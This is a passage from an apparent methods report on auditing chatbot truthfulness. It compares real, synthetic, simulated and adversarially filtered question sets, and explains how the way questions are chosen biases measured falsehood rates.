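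Collecting new answers to old questions doesn't bring the questions up to date. A question from 2023 about the latest phone has a different correct answer now, and WildChat's first release contains no questions about events after May 2024. In longer conversations, the earlier replies still come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, including any mistakes. People also write differently to newer models. Among InVivoGPT's conversations with more than one exchange, the share in which the user took up a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mostly after GPT-4o came out. Users can reply "yes, do that" only when the model has suggested something, which older models did less often.

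ShareChat's conversations run to October 2025, which partly answers this objection. It also covers five chatbots, but 72% of its conversations are with ChatGPT and only 946 are with Claude. On Perplexity, 63% of requests sought information, compared with 34% on ChatGPT, so an auditor who tested Perplexity with ChatGPT's mix of questions would give too little weight to information requests. Williams and colleagues note that because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, it may also predict their behavior better than that of other companies' models.

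Developers can also access a public collection. Hicke and Tomlinson mention that researchers train models on WildChat, and a developer could do the same without intending to cheat on an audit. A model trained on the test questions may answer them more accurately than new questions of the same kind, which would make the measured falsehood rate too low.

An auditor can check whether a model was trained on the public questions by comparing its answers to them with its answers to new questions collected from donors. Suppose the model gives false answers to 3% of 2,000 public questions and 5% of 2,000 new ones on the same topics. The margin of error for that two-point gap is about 1.2 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance, but the new questions may be harder. To test for that, the auditor can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the public questions were released.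 If the older model does equally well on both, training on the public questions is the more likely cause of the gap.

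## Questions written by language models

An auditor who can't get private questions and doesn't trust old public ones can have a language model write new ones. A model can produce thousands of these synthetic queries in an afternoon at little cost. But no user has asked these questions, so the auditor needs separate evidence that a chatbot gives false answers to them at the same rate as in real use.

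### What the generator receives

The main methods differ in how much information about real users reaches the model that writes the questions.

| Starting material | What the model writes | Information about real users |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Questions that each page answers | None |
| Real questions used as seeds | Variations on each example | The wording and subject of individual questions |
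| Invented user profiles | Questions that a person of that description might ask | None, or statistics such as incomes in a postcode area |
| Descriptions of usage groups | Questions that fit a group's title | The group's subject and its share of use |
| Private logs, under differential privacy | Text that resembles the logs as a whole | Common patterns, with noise that hides any one person's text |

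Giving a language model a user profile can lead it to add details that don't belong in the question. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, had six language models write 118,098 searches for Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. Each search was based on a list of filters from the site's search data, such as make and maximum price. Some prompts also included a profile describing a personality or a type of neighborhood. From a list with no location or price, Gemini 3.1 wrote "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster", because its profile included the town and a taste for low prices. Other models reversed a filter, turning a minimum price of £500 into "under £500". If an auditor graded responses to the altered questions against the answers to the original requests, a chatbot that answered correctly would be marked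 wrong.

Seeds bring the generator closest to real users, so they pose the greatest privacy risk. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes a program that masks obvious personal details in a private text and then writes several more abstract versions of it. The program scores each version's similarity to the original, adds noise to the scores and picks the version with the highest result. Another model writes variations on that version, and the program discards those most similar to the originals. The formal privacy guarantee covers only the choice among the abstract versions, which are written directly from the private text. Ma and Rajtmajer tested the program on Reddit posts and medical abstracts, so its performance on chatbot questions is unknown.

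*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several options for a provider that wants a formal privacy guarantee for the whole process. The provider can train a generator on its logs while limiting each text's influence and adding noise. It can also use private evolution, in which a public model writes candidate texts, each private text counts as a vote for the nearest candidate, and the model writes variations on the candidates with the most votes after noise is added to the counts. Repeating these steps brings the candidates closer to the logs.

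Bao and colleagues propose a third method that needs no training. Software groups the texts by meaning, as Clio does. It keeps only the groups that hold many texts, publishes a noisy average of the numbers that represent each group's texts, and turns the averages back into text. The method limits the chance that any output lands near an infrequent text, which the researchers define as one with fewer than t texts within a distance r of it. This protects someone with an unusual question but, like dropping small groups from a usage summary, it can make the test too easy.

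### Three levels of fidelity

A synthetic set can resemble real questions in its surface form, its distribution or its outcome.

*Surface form* means length, wording and grammar. An auditor can measure it by counting words. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) found that "what" made up 7.14% of the words in a set of real search queries and 3.75% in model-written queries. The model-written queries were also longer.

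*Distribution* means how common each kind of question or behavior is. For topics, the auditor can calculate the total variation distance D, but many researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. If P and Q are the real and synthetic shares, and M is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P ÷ M)

JS is 0 bits for identical mixes and 1 bit for mixes with nothing in common. If lookups make up 80% of real questions and 50% of synthetic ones, and all other questions form a single category, JS is about 0.07 bits and D is 0.3. Another test is to train a classifier to tell real questions from synthetic ones. If it finds no difference, it should be right about half the time on equal numbers of each.

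*Outcome* means that models give false answers equally often on both sets. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind for agents, running several of them on real and synthetic tasks and averaging the absolute differences between each agent's two success rates. A truthfulness audit would compare falsehood rates instead.

An audit reports a falsehood rate, so only a match in outcome validates it. The other two levels are useful early warnings because an auditor can check them before grading any answers, but a set can pass both and still give the wrong rate. Suppose people ask a chatbot when various historical figures were born. Half the questions concern famous people, and 2% of those answers are false. The other half concern obscure people, and 20% of those answers are false. A generator that works from popular encyclopedia pages writes 90% of its questions about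 famous people. Every question in both sets is on the same topic and has the form "When was this person born?", so the lengths match and JS is zero. A classifier without information about fame could hardly separate the sets. Yet the true falsehood rate is 11%, and the synthetic set gives 3.8%.

Conversely, a classifier might easily spot a set of stiffly worded questions that still gives the right falsehood rate, because the stiff wording doesn't affect the answers.

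Synthetic queries can exaggerate the benefit of a search method, even when they are written in the style of real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 real searches of the Danish National Encyclopedia, typically a topic name or a short keyword phrase, with 1,000 keyword phrases written by a language model. It tested ordinary search against a slower method in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system looks for articles that resemble it. With real queries, the slower method raised the share that found any article from 72.2% to 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 points. With the synthetic phrases, the gain was 32.9 points. Hussain and Nielbo attribute such gaps to length and vocabulary. Real users mostly name a topic, which ordinary search matches directly, while the study's synthetic queries were longer on average and used more varied words that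 overlap less with the articles.

### Student questions at a Polish university

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) give the most detailed comparison of generated questions with ones that people say they needed answered. They studied a chatbot that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook, on its default settings, wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. Kucia and Gawlik also surveyed students about questions they had recently needed answered, and kept 322 from 89 respondents.

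| | Generated | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Questions with no fixed source page | 0% | 49% |
| Different source pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that needed the most popular page | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Right page among the first five results | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.55 |

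The last three rows cover only the 165 student questions that had a fixed source page. The ranges in the final row come from three versions of the search software.

The generated questions differ from the students' questions at every level the researchers measured. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their topic distributions is 0.203 bits. In bits, this divergence can't exceed the share of generated questions that would have to change topic to match the students' mix, so that share is at least a fifth.

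Neither the size of the generated set nor its topics explain the gap in search results. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions each, and the best version of the software scored at least 0.82 on every sample. The gap also remained after they controlled for topic, and the software scored lower on student questions in six of the seven largest shared topics. Reweighting the generated questions by topic would therefore not have predicted the results on student questions.

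The paper also argues that generated questions can lead a developer to choose the wrong software. A hybrid search that combines meaning with keywords scored highest on generated questions, at 0.896, but on the students' questions it scored 0.527, below the 0.545 of a search by meaning alone. That gap is three questions out of 165 and could easily be chance. The stronger finding is that hybrid search took eight times as long as the fastest version but lost its whole advantage over it on the students' questions, where both scored 0.527. Even these scores overstate how well the software works, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also score 0.545 on the student set.

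The student questions came from a survey, not from the chatbot's logs. Kucia and Gawlik suggest that tired respondents may have written less than they would type to a chatbot, which would exaggerate the difference in length. Several questions came from the same student, so the margins of error are wider than the paper's tests assume. A developer who wrote careful instructions for the generator might get more realistic questions than the default settings produced.

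Retrieval scores also don't measure truthfulness, so a fall of 30 points or more doesn't imply a similar rise in false statements. A chatbot that misses the right page may decline to answer rather than say something false, and it may still misread a page it finds.

The 49% of students' questions without a source page may matter more for truthfulness. These questions depended on personal circumstances, needed live information or were too vague to match with one page. Suppose the chatbot gives false answers to 2% of questions that have a source page and guesses wrongly on 20% of those that don't. It would answer 10.8% of the students' questions falsely, but the rate on a test generated from documents would be about 2%, because every question in it has a page with the answer.

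### Seeds and the length of queries

Using real examples as seeds makes generated questions more realistic, but by less than one might expect. Before Airbnb launched a search tool that accepts ordinary language, it had no real queries to learn from. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company collected about 500 seeds by giving people a travel scenario and asking what they would type. A model then received a seed and details of two listings from the same search, and wrote a query that suited the more popular one. After launch, the researchers compared the generated queries with 7,165 real ones.

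| Source of queries | 1–2 words | 3–8 words | 9 or more words | Divergence from real lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without seeds, one listing | 0% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 9.51 |
| Model with survey seeds as examples | 0% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 9.33 |
| CASTLE with survey seeds | 3.9% | 85.3% | 10.8% | 1.01 |
| CASTLE with real queries as seeds | 8.1% | 86.7% | 5.2% | 0.75 |
| The survey seeds themselves | 15.6% | 56.8% | 27.6% | 0.15 |
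| Real users | 34.9% | 55.1% | 10.0% | 0 |

Much of the drop from 9.33 to 1.01 probably comes from writing a few very short queries instead of none, because the KL formula used in the last column gives a very high score when the synthetic set has none of something common in real use. Real users still wrote very short queries about nine times as often as CASTLE did with survey seeds. Even using real queries as seeds raised the share to only 8.1%. Wei and colleagues explain that a model given a detailed listing tends to use the details, writing "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort" where a user would type "cabin".

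CASTLE did better on content, as the mix of features in its queries, such as amenities and locations, was slightly closer to real use than the mix in the survey seeds. An auditor who checked only the subject matter would therefore have approved the queries.

Searches that people write for a survey or study can also be longer than real ones. Airbnb's survey respondents averaged 7.2 words per search, compared with 4.4 in real searches. At Autotrader, real users averaged 4.8 words, volunteers who wrote searches for the study averaged 14.3, and the language models averaged 17.6.

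Ventirozos and colleagues' results show how this could mislead someone who validates a generator. They trained search-interpreting software on each of nine synthetic sets of searches, then scored it on searches that volunteers had written from a scenario. The software did better when its training set was closer to the volunteers' searches (the correlation between distance and score was −0.917). For distance from real traffic, the correlation was only −0.350, which could be chance with nine sets. An auditor who tunes a generator to survey answers may therefore get questions that resemble those answers but not what people ask when they use the product.

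### Simulated users

A test of longer conversations needs someone to reply to the chatbot, and a language model can do this too. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 of these user simulators with real users in WildChat. The researchers took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, gave each simulator the users' goals, and let it talk to a chatbot. Another model described how the user behaved in each conversation, such as how much detail they gave and how they reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and simulated behavior.

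| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

The first row is the most useful part of the design because it shows how much two groups of real people differ. The best simulator for coding was about nine times as far from real users as the two groups of real users were from each other. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated behavior 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator.

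When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations instead of descriptions of behavior, the divergences were low for every simulator. They attributed this to shared words and subjects, which hid the differences in behavior. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the way people reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but it did not reproduce their curt, businesslike messages, and it added greetings and thanks that real users rarely write.

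*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 31 simulators and 451 people given the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. This could make a chatbot look more truthful than it is, because the chatbot would have fewer missing details to guess. It could also explain why Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did much better than real people with the same chatbots.

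The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulation made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. These errors partly cancel in an average, so a simulator could give roughly the right overall success rate but the wrong rate for each level of difficulty. Simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so it is a poor basis for comparing how well a chatbot serves different groups. All these results concern task completion rather than false statements.

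### Whether synthetic questions rank systems correctly

Some researchers validate synthetic questions by checking that systems rank in the same order on them as on real questions. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) applies this test to searches for things whose names people have forgotten. The test is reasonable for choosing a search engine, but synthetic questions could halve every system's error rate and still pass.

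Even the ranking is unreliable when systems use different language models, which is the comparison that interests an auditor most. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, used four collections of documents, each with about 100 questions from people and 100 from GPT-4o. They compared the rankings from the two sets of questions using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When they changed only how a system searched the documents, τ averaged 0.84 if they scored answers by shared phrases and 0.67 if they scored them by similarity of meaning. They tested four search settings, so a single pair in the wrong order lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. When they changed the language model that wrote the answers, agreement was often low and sometimes negative. They suspect that the style of GPT-4o's questions favored certain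 models. Systems also consistently scored worse on the human questions, so the synthetic ones were too easy.

Rahmani and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about rankings. Using data from a 2023 search competition, they compared systems' scores on 51 real queries and 31 queries written by GPT-4 or an older model, T5. Systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries, but the two sets ranked them in a moderately to highly similar order. Systems built on GPT-4 tended to have an advantage on queries written by GPT-4. An auditor who compares chatbots from several companies should therefore not let one company's model write all the questions.

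Rankings can also stay stable when the questions are heavily altered. Wang and colleagues hid up to 90% of the words in real instructions and had a model fill the gaps. The steps needed to complete the tasks became less like the real ones, but the three agents mostly kept their order because the stronger models still beat the weaker ones.

### Where synthetic questions are useful

The best reason to use synthetic questions is that they can cover subjects real users rarely ask about. A random sample of 7,000 real questions might contain two about a rare drug interaction, while a language model can write 500. The auditor can then report a separate falsehood rate for that subject, as long as readers understand that the rate applies only to the synthetic questions.

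Another advantage is that questions a model writes from public documents reveal nothing about users, so an auditor can publish them and let others repeat the test. If the source material is private, the questions may need nearly as much protection as user logs.

A developer also can't have trained a model on questions written after its training ended, although the training data may include the documents the questions are based on. Once the auditor publishes the questions or sends them to a company that keeps its customers' inputs, developers could train later models on them, so each audit needs a new set.

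### Calibration with a small real sample

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launching a chatbot. That is enough to show that people write questions of seven words instead of sixteen, or that half their questions have no source page, but too few to check a falsehood rate. With 100 questions and a true rate of 5%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

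To check the outcome, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of checkable questions from the product's logs. If they are private, the provider can run and grade the test inside its own systems.
2. Generate a synthetic set with the same topic shares, and keep the sampled questions hidden from the generator.
3. Have several models answer both sets, with the same product settings and the same grader.
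4. Calculate the difference in falsehood rates for each model, overall and for each large topic.
5. Accept the synthetic set only if every difference, including its margin of error, stays within a limit chosen in advance.
6. If the set fails, change the generator and repeat the check with new real questions. Reusing the old ones would reward a generator that happens to fit that sample.

Suppose a model gives false answers to 6% of 1,000 real questions and 4% of 10,000 synthetic ones. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of about 1.5, so the true gap probably lies between 0.5 and 3.5 points. The synthetic set fails if the limit is one point. Generating another 100,000 synthetic questions would barely reduce the margin, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the real sample. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,500 real questions in total.

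With that many real questions, the auditor could estimate the model's falsehood rate directly from them, to within about one percentage point. Calibration therefore saves effort only if the auditor can reuse the synthetic set for other models. Suppose three older models have real rates of 3%, 6% and 9% and synthetic rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. Each real rate is 1.5 times the synthetic one, so a new model with a synthetic rate of 2.4% probably has a real rate of about 3.6%. If the ratios for the older models had instead been 0.8, 1.5 and 3, the new model's real rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 7.2%.

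The auditor can test whether the ratio holds for other models by leaving out one model, predicting its real rate from the others and comparing the prediction with the measured rate. Newer models may still behave differently from all the older ones, for example by declining more of the questions that no document answers. The auditor can catch such a change by drawing a fresh sample of real questions for each major release. This sample could be smaller than the original if the auditor only wants to detect large errors.

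## Expert-written and adversarially filtered question sets

People can also write or choose the test questions. This takes longer than having a language model write them, but the questions usually come with reference answers that someone has checked. Most of the best-known truthfulness tests are built this way. Their builders often add adversarial filtering, keeping only the questions that one or more reference models answered wrongly. This makes the test harder, but it also makes the score a poor guide to how often users get false answers.

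### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, an early and influential set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried their first questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. The best model in the study was truthful on 58% of the full set, and a human participant was truthful on 94%.

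Lin and colleagues didn't collect the TruthfulQA questions from a deployed system, and they warn that the scores may overestimate or underestimate truthfulness in use. The scores could be too low because misconceptions are probably a small part of what people ask about, and the largest GPT-3 model did well when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. They could be too high because the set doesn't cover long answers or extended conversations, which give a model more chances to make a mistake.

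*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, the set behind the AI Overviews dispute. OpenAI had trainers write its 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that won't change over time. A trainer could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two trainers' answers matched. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

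Each rule makes the questions less like real use. Requiring a single permanent answer excludes current events, comparisons and most advice. The trainers' habits also shaped the set. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, a third of the answers are dates, and 119 questions are about the founding of Colombian municipalities.

### SimpleQA Verified

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, counted those Colombian questions while building Google's cleaned-up version of the set.

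| Step | Questions left | Effect on representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Start with SimpleQA | 4,326 | |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | Reduces the influence of any one trainer's interests |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | Same |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | May lose facts that only a few sites publish |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | Makes the mix more even, which real use isn't |
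| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | Loses questions with disputed answers |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | Makes the set harder |

The researchers also favored hard questions in several of the earlier steps. When choosing among similar questions, they looked for one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly.

The cleaning and filtering had opposite effects on scores. Resolving the conflicting sources and accepting a range of numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original set. This weakens Oumi's defense of SimpleQA, which relied on Gemini models scoring about the same on both versions. The scores can be close even if the faulty answers noticeably affected them, because the researchers deliberately made the cleaned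 set harder.

Both sets mainly test what a model remembers. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores when models can use tools such as web search, so a score from memory alone is a poor predictor of how accurately a chatbot that searches will answer.

### FACTS Parametric

Google's FACTS Parametric, which also tests memory, starts closer to real use. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, built its 2,104 questions as follows:

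1. Collect questions that many users have shown interest in, and choose the least frequent topics among them.
2. Keep questions that ask for one stable fact.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro search for an answer, and keep the question only if a Wikipedia page supports that answer.
4. Have five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answer from memory, and keep only the questions that all five missed.
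5. Have three people check each question and answer.

The first step gives the set some realistic wording, such as "kevin abstract hometown". But the researchers chose rare topics because popular ones tend to be easy, and the fourth step removed every question that any of the five models got right. They say the resulting mix of topics shows challenging questions "as they appear in real-world traffic". The topics themselves could match those in real traffic, but the steps don't preserve how common each topic or level of difficulty is.

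The published score is accuracy, which isn't the same as truthfulness. The table gives December 2025 results for four of the fifteen models. The last column is 100% minus the first two, so it may include a few answers that the grader couldn't judge.

| Model | Correct | No answer given | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 56% |
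| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16% |

GPT-5 mini ranked fourteenth in accuracy but gave the smallest share of false answers, because it declined to answer most of the questions. An auditor who counts false statements would rank the models quite differently from the leaderboard.

### CitizenQuery-UK

CitizenQuery-UK covers British government services, a subject where errors can lead people to lose money or legal status. Its questions have no adversarial filter, but Majithia and colleagues used a language model, Qwen 2.5, instead of experts to write both the questions and the expected answers. The model wrote each question for an invented person with a given age, income, education and region. Three people twice checked the same 100 question-and-answer pairs, under 0.5% of the set.

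In the tests published in February 2026, average scores ranged from about 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines two measures, the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports and the share of the expected answer that the model covers. A true claim therefore counts against the model if the expected answer omits it.

The judge may also have been too lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku made an average of about 17 more claims than the expected answer contained. For Haiku to score 0.87, the judge, a small Llama model, must have accepted at least 77% of Haiku's claims as supported by the much shorter expected answer. These scores can show large differences between models, but they can't be converted into falsehood rates.

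### Two equally truthful models after filtering

Suppose Models A and B each give false answers to 10% of 10,000 natural questions, and their errors are independent. An auditor keeps only the 1,000 questions that Model A got wrong. If Model A repeats its answers, it's wrong on all of them. Model B is wrong on about 100, or 10%. The models are equally truthful, but Model A's error rate on the filtered test is ten times as high. Filtering with Model B instead would reverse the result.

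Real models share many errors, which makes a filtered test harder for all of them. Let p be the error rate that the two models have in common, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models miss exactly the same questions. Model B's error rate on the questions that Model A missed is then

p + ρ(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on the same true and false claims and measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false ones. The average correlation was 0.25 for the models' written verdicts. The study also used probes, small programs that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families.

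| Correlation between errors | Model B's error rate on the kept questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% |
| 0.36 | 42.4% |
| 1 | 100% |

If those correlations held for factual questions, a model from the filter's own family could get 42% of the test questions wrong, while an equally truthful model from another company got about 33% wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models from the same developer more often give the same wrong answer. The more accurate models had more errors in common, so the errors of today's best models are probably not independent.

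### Why the score doesn't give a rate in use

An auditor can't work backward from the filtered score to the true rate, even knowing that Model A missed 10% of the original questions. Let f be Model B's error rate on the kept questions and g its rate on the discarded ones. Its error rate on all the original questions is

10% × f + 90% × g

If the kept questions are a tenth of the original set and the rate on them (f) is 32.5%, they contribute 3.25 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate is then 10% if the rate on the discarded questions (g) is 7.5%, but about 4.2% if g is 1%. The filtered test gives the same score in both cases. Reweighting can't fix this, because the test contains none of the discarded questions.

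The set's builder could fix much of the problem by saving the discarded questions and testing each model on a random sample of them. With 2,000 discarded questions and the 1,000 kept ones, the auditor could estimate the 10% rate to within about one percentage point. This estimate would apply to the original pool of questions, which must itself resemble real use.

Using several models as filters is fairer to each of them but moves the test further from ordinary questions. If five models each missed 10% of questions independently, all five would miss only one question in 100,000. Shared errors make such questions more common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that in some areas, including open-ended mathematics and coding, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as would be expected from the correlations between pairs.

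Questions that every model misses can be very rare even when models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A filter that required every model to fail would have kept only 1.6% of that test.

### Experiments with filtered tests

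Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing test sets separately with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on the questions that remained. On one set, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, while guessing would give about 33%.

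Filtering usually lowered the filter model's score the most. When the same base model was used to filter a set and then tested on it, its rank almost always fell, typically by several places, and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. These results confirm that filtering can make a comparison unfair. But scores fell for nearly every model, which shows that the models' errors weren't independent. The experiments used models from before chatbots, on tasks with a few fixed answers, so the size of the effect may differ for factual questions today.

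Evidence from the factual sets is less clear. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered part of TruthfulQA, but the filtered questions may also have been harder from the start. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o, which had served as a filter, scored 3.5 points lower than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another filter model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. These drops fit the theory, but the third filter was an older Gemini model, and the newer Gemini models showed no significant loss.

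Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Phang and colleagues found that human annotators had agreed less on the questions left after filtering. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and the filter model gives false answers to 10% of the other 970. The filter keeps those 97. It also keeps all 30 faulty questions if the model answers them correctly, because its answers won't match the reference answers. Faulty questions then make up 24% of the filtered set, compared with 3% of the original, and a perfect model would be marked wrong on all of them. People therefore need to check the reference answers after filtering, as they did for SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric.

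### OpenAI's Challenging Prompts

OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Over several releases, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared this set with deployment simulation, which uses a representative sample of traffic, to see which better predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common in a new model.

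The 27 comparisons covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Representative traffic predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Across all 27, representative traffic was correct in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content. The models gave no unsafe answers to those prompts before or after any release, so the set predicted no change. Without those three cases, representative traffic was right in 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But the excluded misses still matter, because the real rate of unsafe answers about extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the set produced none.

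The results for hateful content show that a difficult set can mislead even when it gets each change right.

| Model | Hateful answers per 100,000 in real traffic | Unsafe answers on the hate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 5.7% |

The rate on the Challenging Prompts rose, fell and rose again, as the real rate did. But from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the real rate more than tripled while the rate on the Challenging Prompts halved. The rate on the Challenging Prompts was about 1,000 times the real rate for GPT-5 and about 150 times the real rate for GPT-5.4, so no fixed conversion factor would have worked.

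Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the scores into rates by fitting a separate formula for each kind of content to the three earlier models. For help with nonviolent wrongdoing, the formula predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4 and deployment simulation predicted 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4. Deployment simulation was closer to the real rate for six of the nine kinds of content, and the converted scores were closer for harassment, self-harm and violence.

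This comparison covers only disallowed content. The study also tracked fabricated facts but had no Challenging Prompts for them. Factual errors are much more common than disallowed content and may be easier to predict from difficult prompts. OpenAI could test this, since it already measures factuality on conversations that users flagged for errors.

### What curated sets do well

The main advantage of curated sets over a sample of traffic is that every question has a checked answer. When Wei and colleagues read 300 of SimpleQA's automated grades, they disagreed with only two. People disagreed far more often with the grader in OpenAI's factuality test on ChatGPT prompts, probably because that grader had to find its own evidence for whatever the model wrote.

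Like synthetic questions, curated sets can cover rare and serious topics, such as dangerous drug combinations. Experts can also include the mistakes they consider most harmful, even if no one has asked about them yet.

Auditors need fewer questions to distinguish good models when the questions are harder. Suppose two models give false answers to 1% and 1.5% of real questions. An auditor would need about 7,700 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates on a harder set are 20% and 30%, about 290 are enough. This is useful during development, as long as the model that does better on the hard set also does better in real use. Adversarial filtering can make that untrue, so developers should avoid comparing a model used for filtering with other models on the resulting set.

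Fixed questions also make results comparable between companies and over time. That advantage fades when models have trained on published questions or when nearly every model gets them right. FACTS Parametric keeps half its questions private to slow the first problem. Replacing an old set with a comparable new one can also be difficult. *Benchmark Inflation* couldn't produce a matching version of TruthfulQA's filtered part because the GPT-3 model used for the filtering was no longer available.

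### Whether easy questions waste effort

One objection to representative samples is that an auditor spends most of the budget checking answers that are nearly always right. Suppose 90% of real questions are easy and the model answers 1% of them falsely, while the other 10% are hard and it answers 20% of them falsely. The overall rate of false answers is 2.9%. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, about 900 are easy, and only about nine of the answers to those are false.

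Those 900 questions are still essential. If the model got 3% of the easy questions wrong instead of 1%, its overall error rate would be 4.7%, and an audit that used only hard questions wouldn't detect the change.

The objection is partly right, though, because the auditor can do better than choosing real questions at random. The auditor can sort them into easy and hard before seeing any answers, choose more of the hard ones, and then reweight the results. The margin of error is lowest when about 310 of the 1,000 questions are hard and 690 are easy, so even the most efficient sample is mostly easy questions. This mix reduces the margin from about 1.0 points to 0.8, which would otherwise take nearly 1,700 randomly chosen questions. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for finding rare failures, in which the auditor samples risky conversations more heavily and then corrects for it.

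This differs from adversarial filtering because every real question has a known chance of selection. Filtering gives the discarded questions no chance at all.

### Claims that each set can support

The wording of a published result should match how the auditor chose the questions. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Questions | A claim they can support | A claim they can't support |
|---|---|---|
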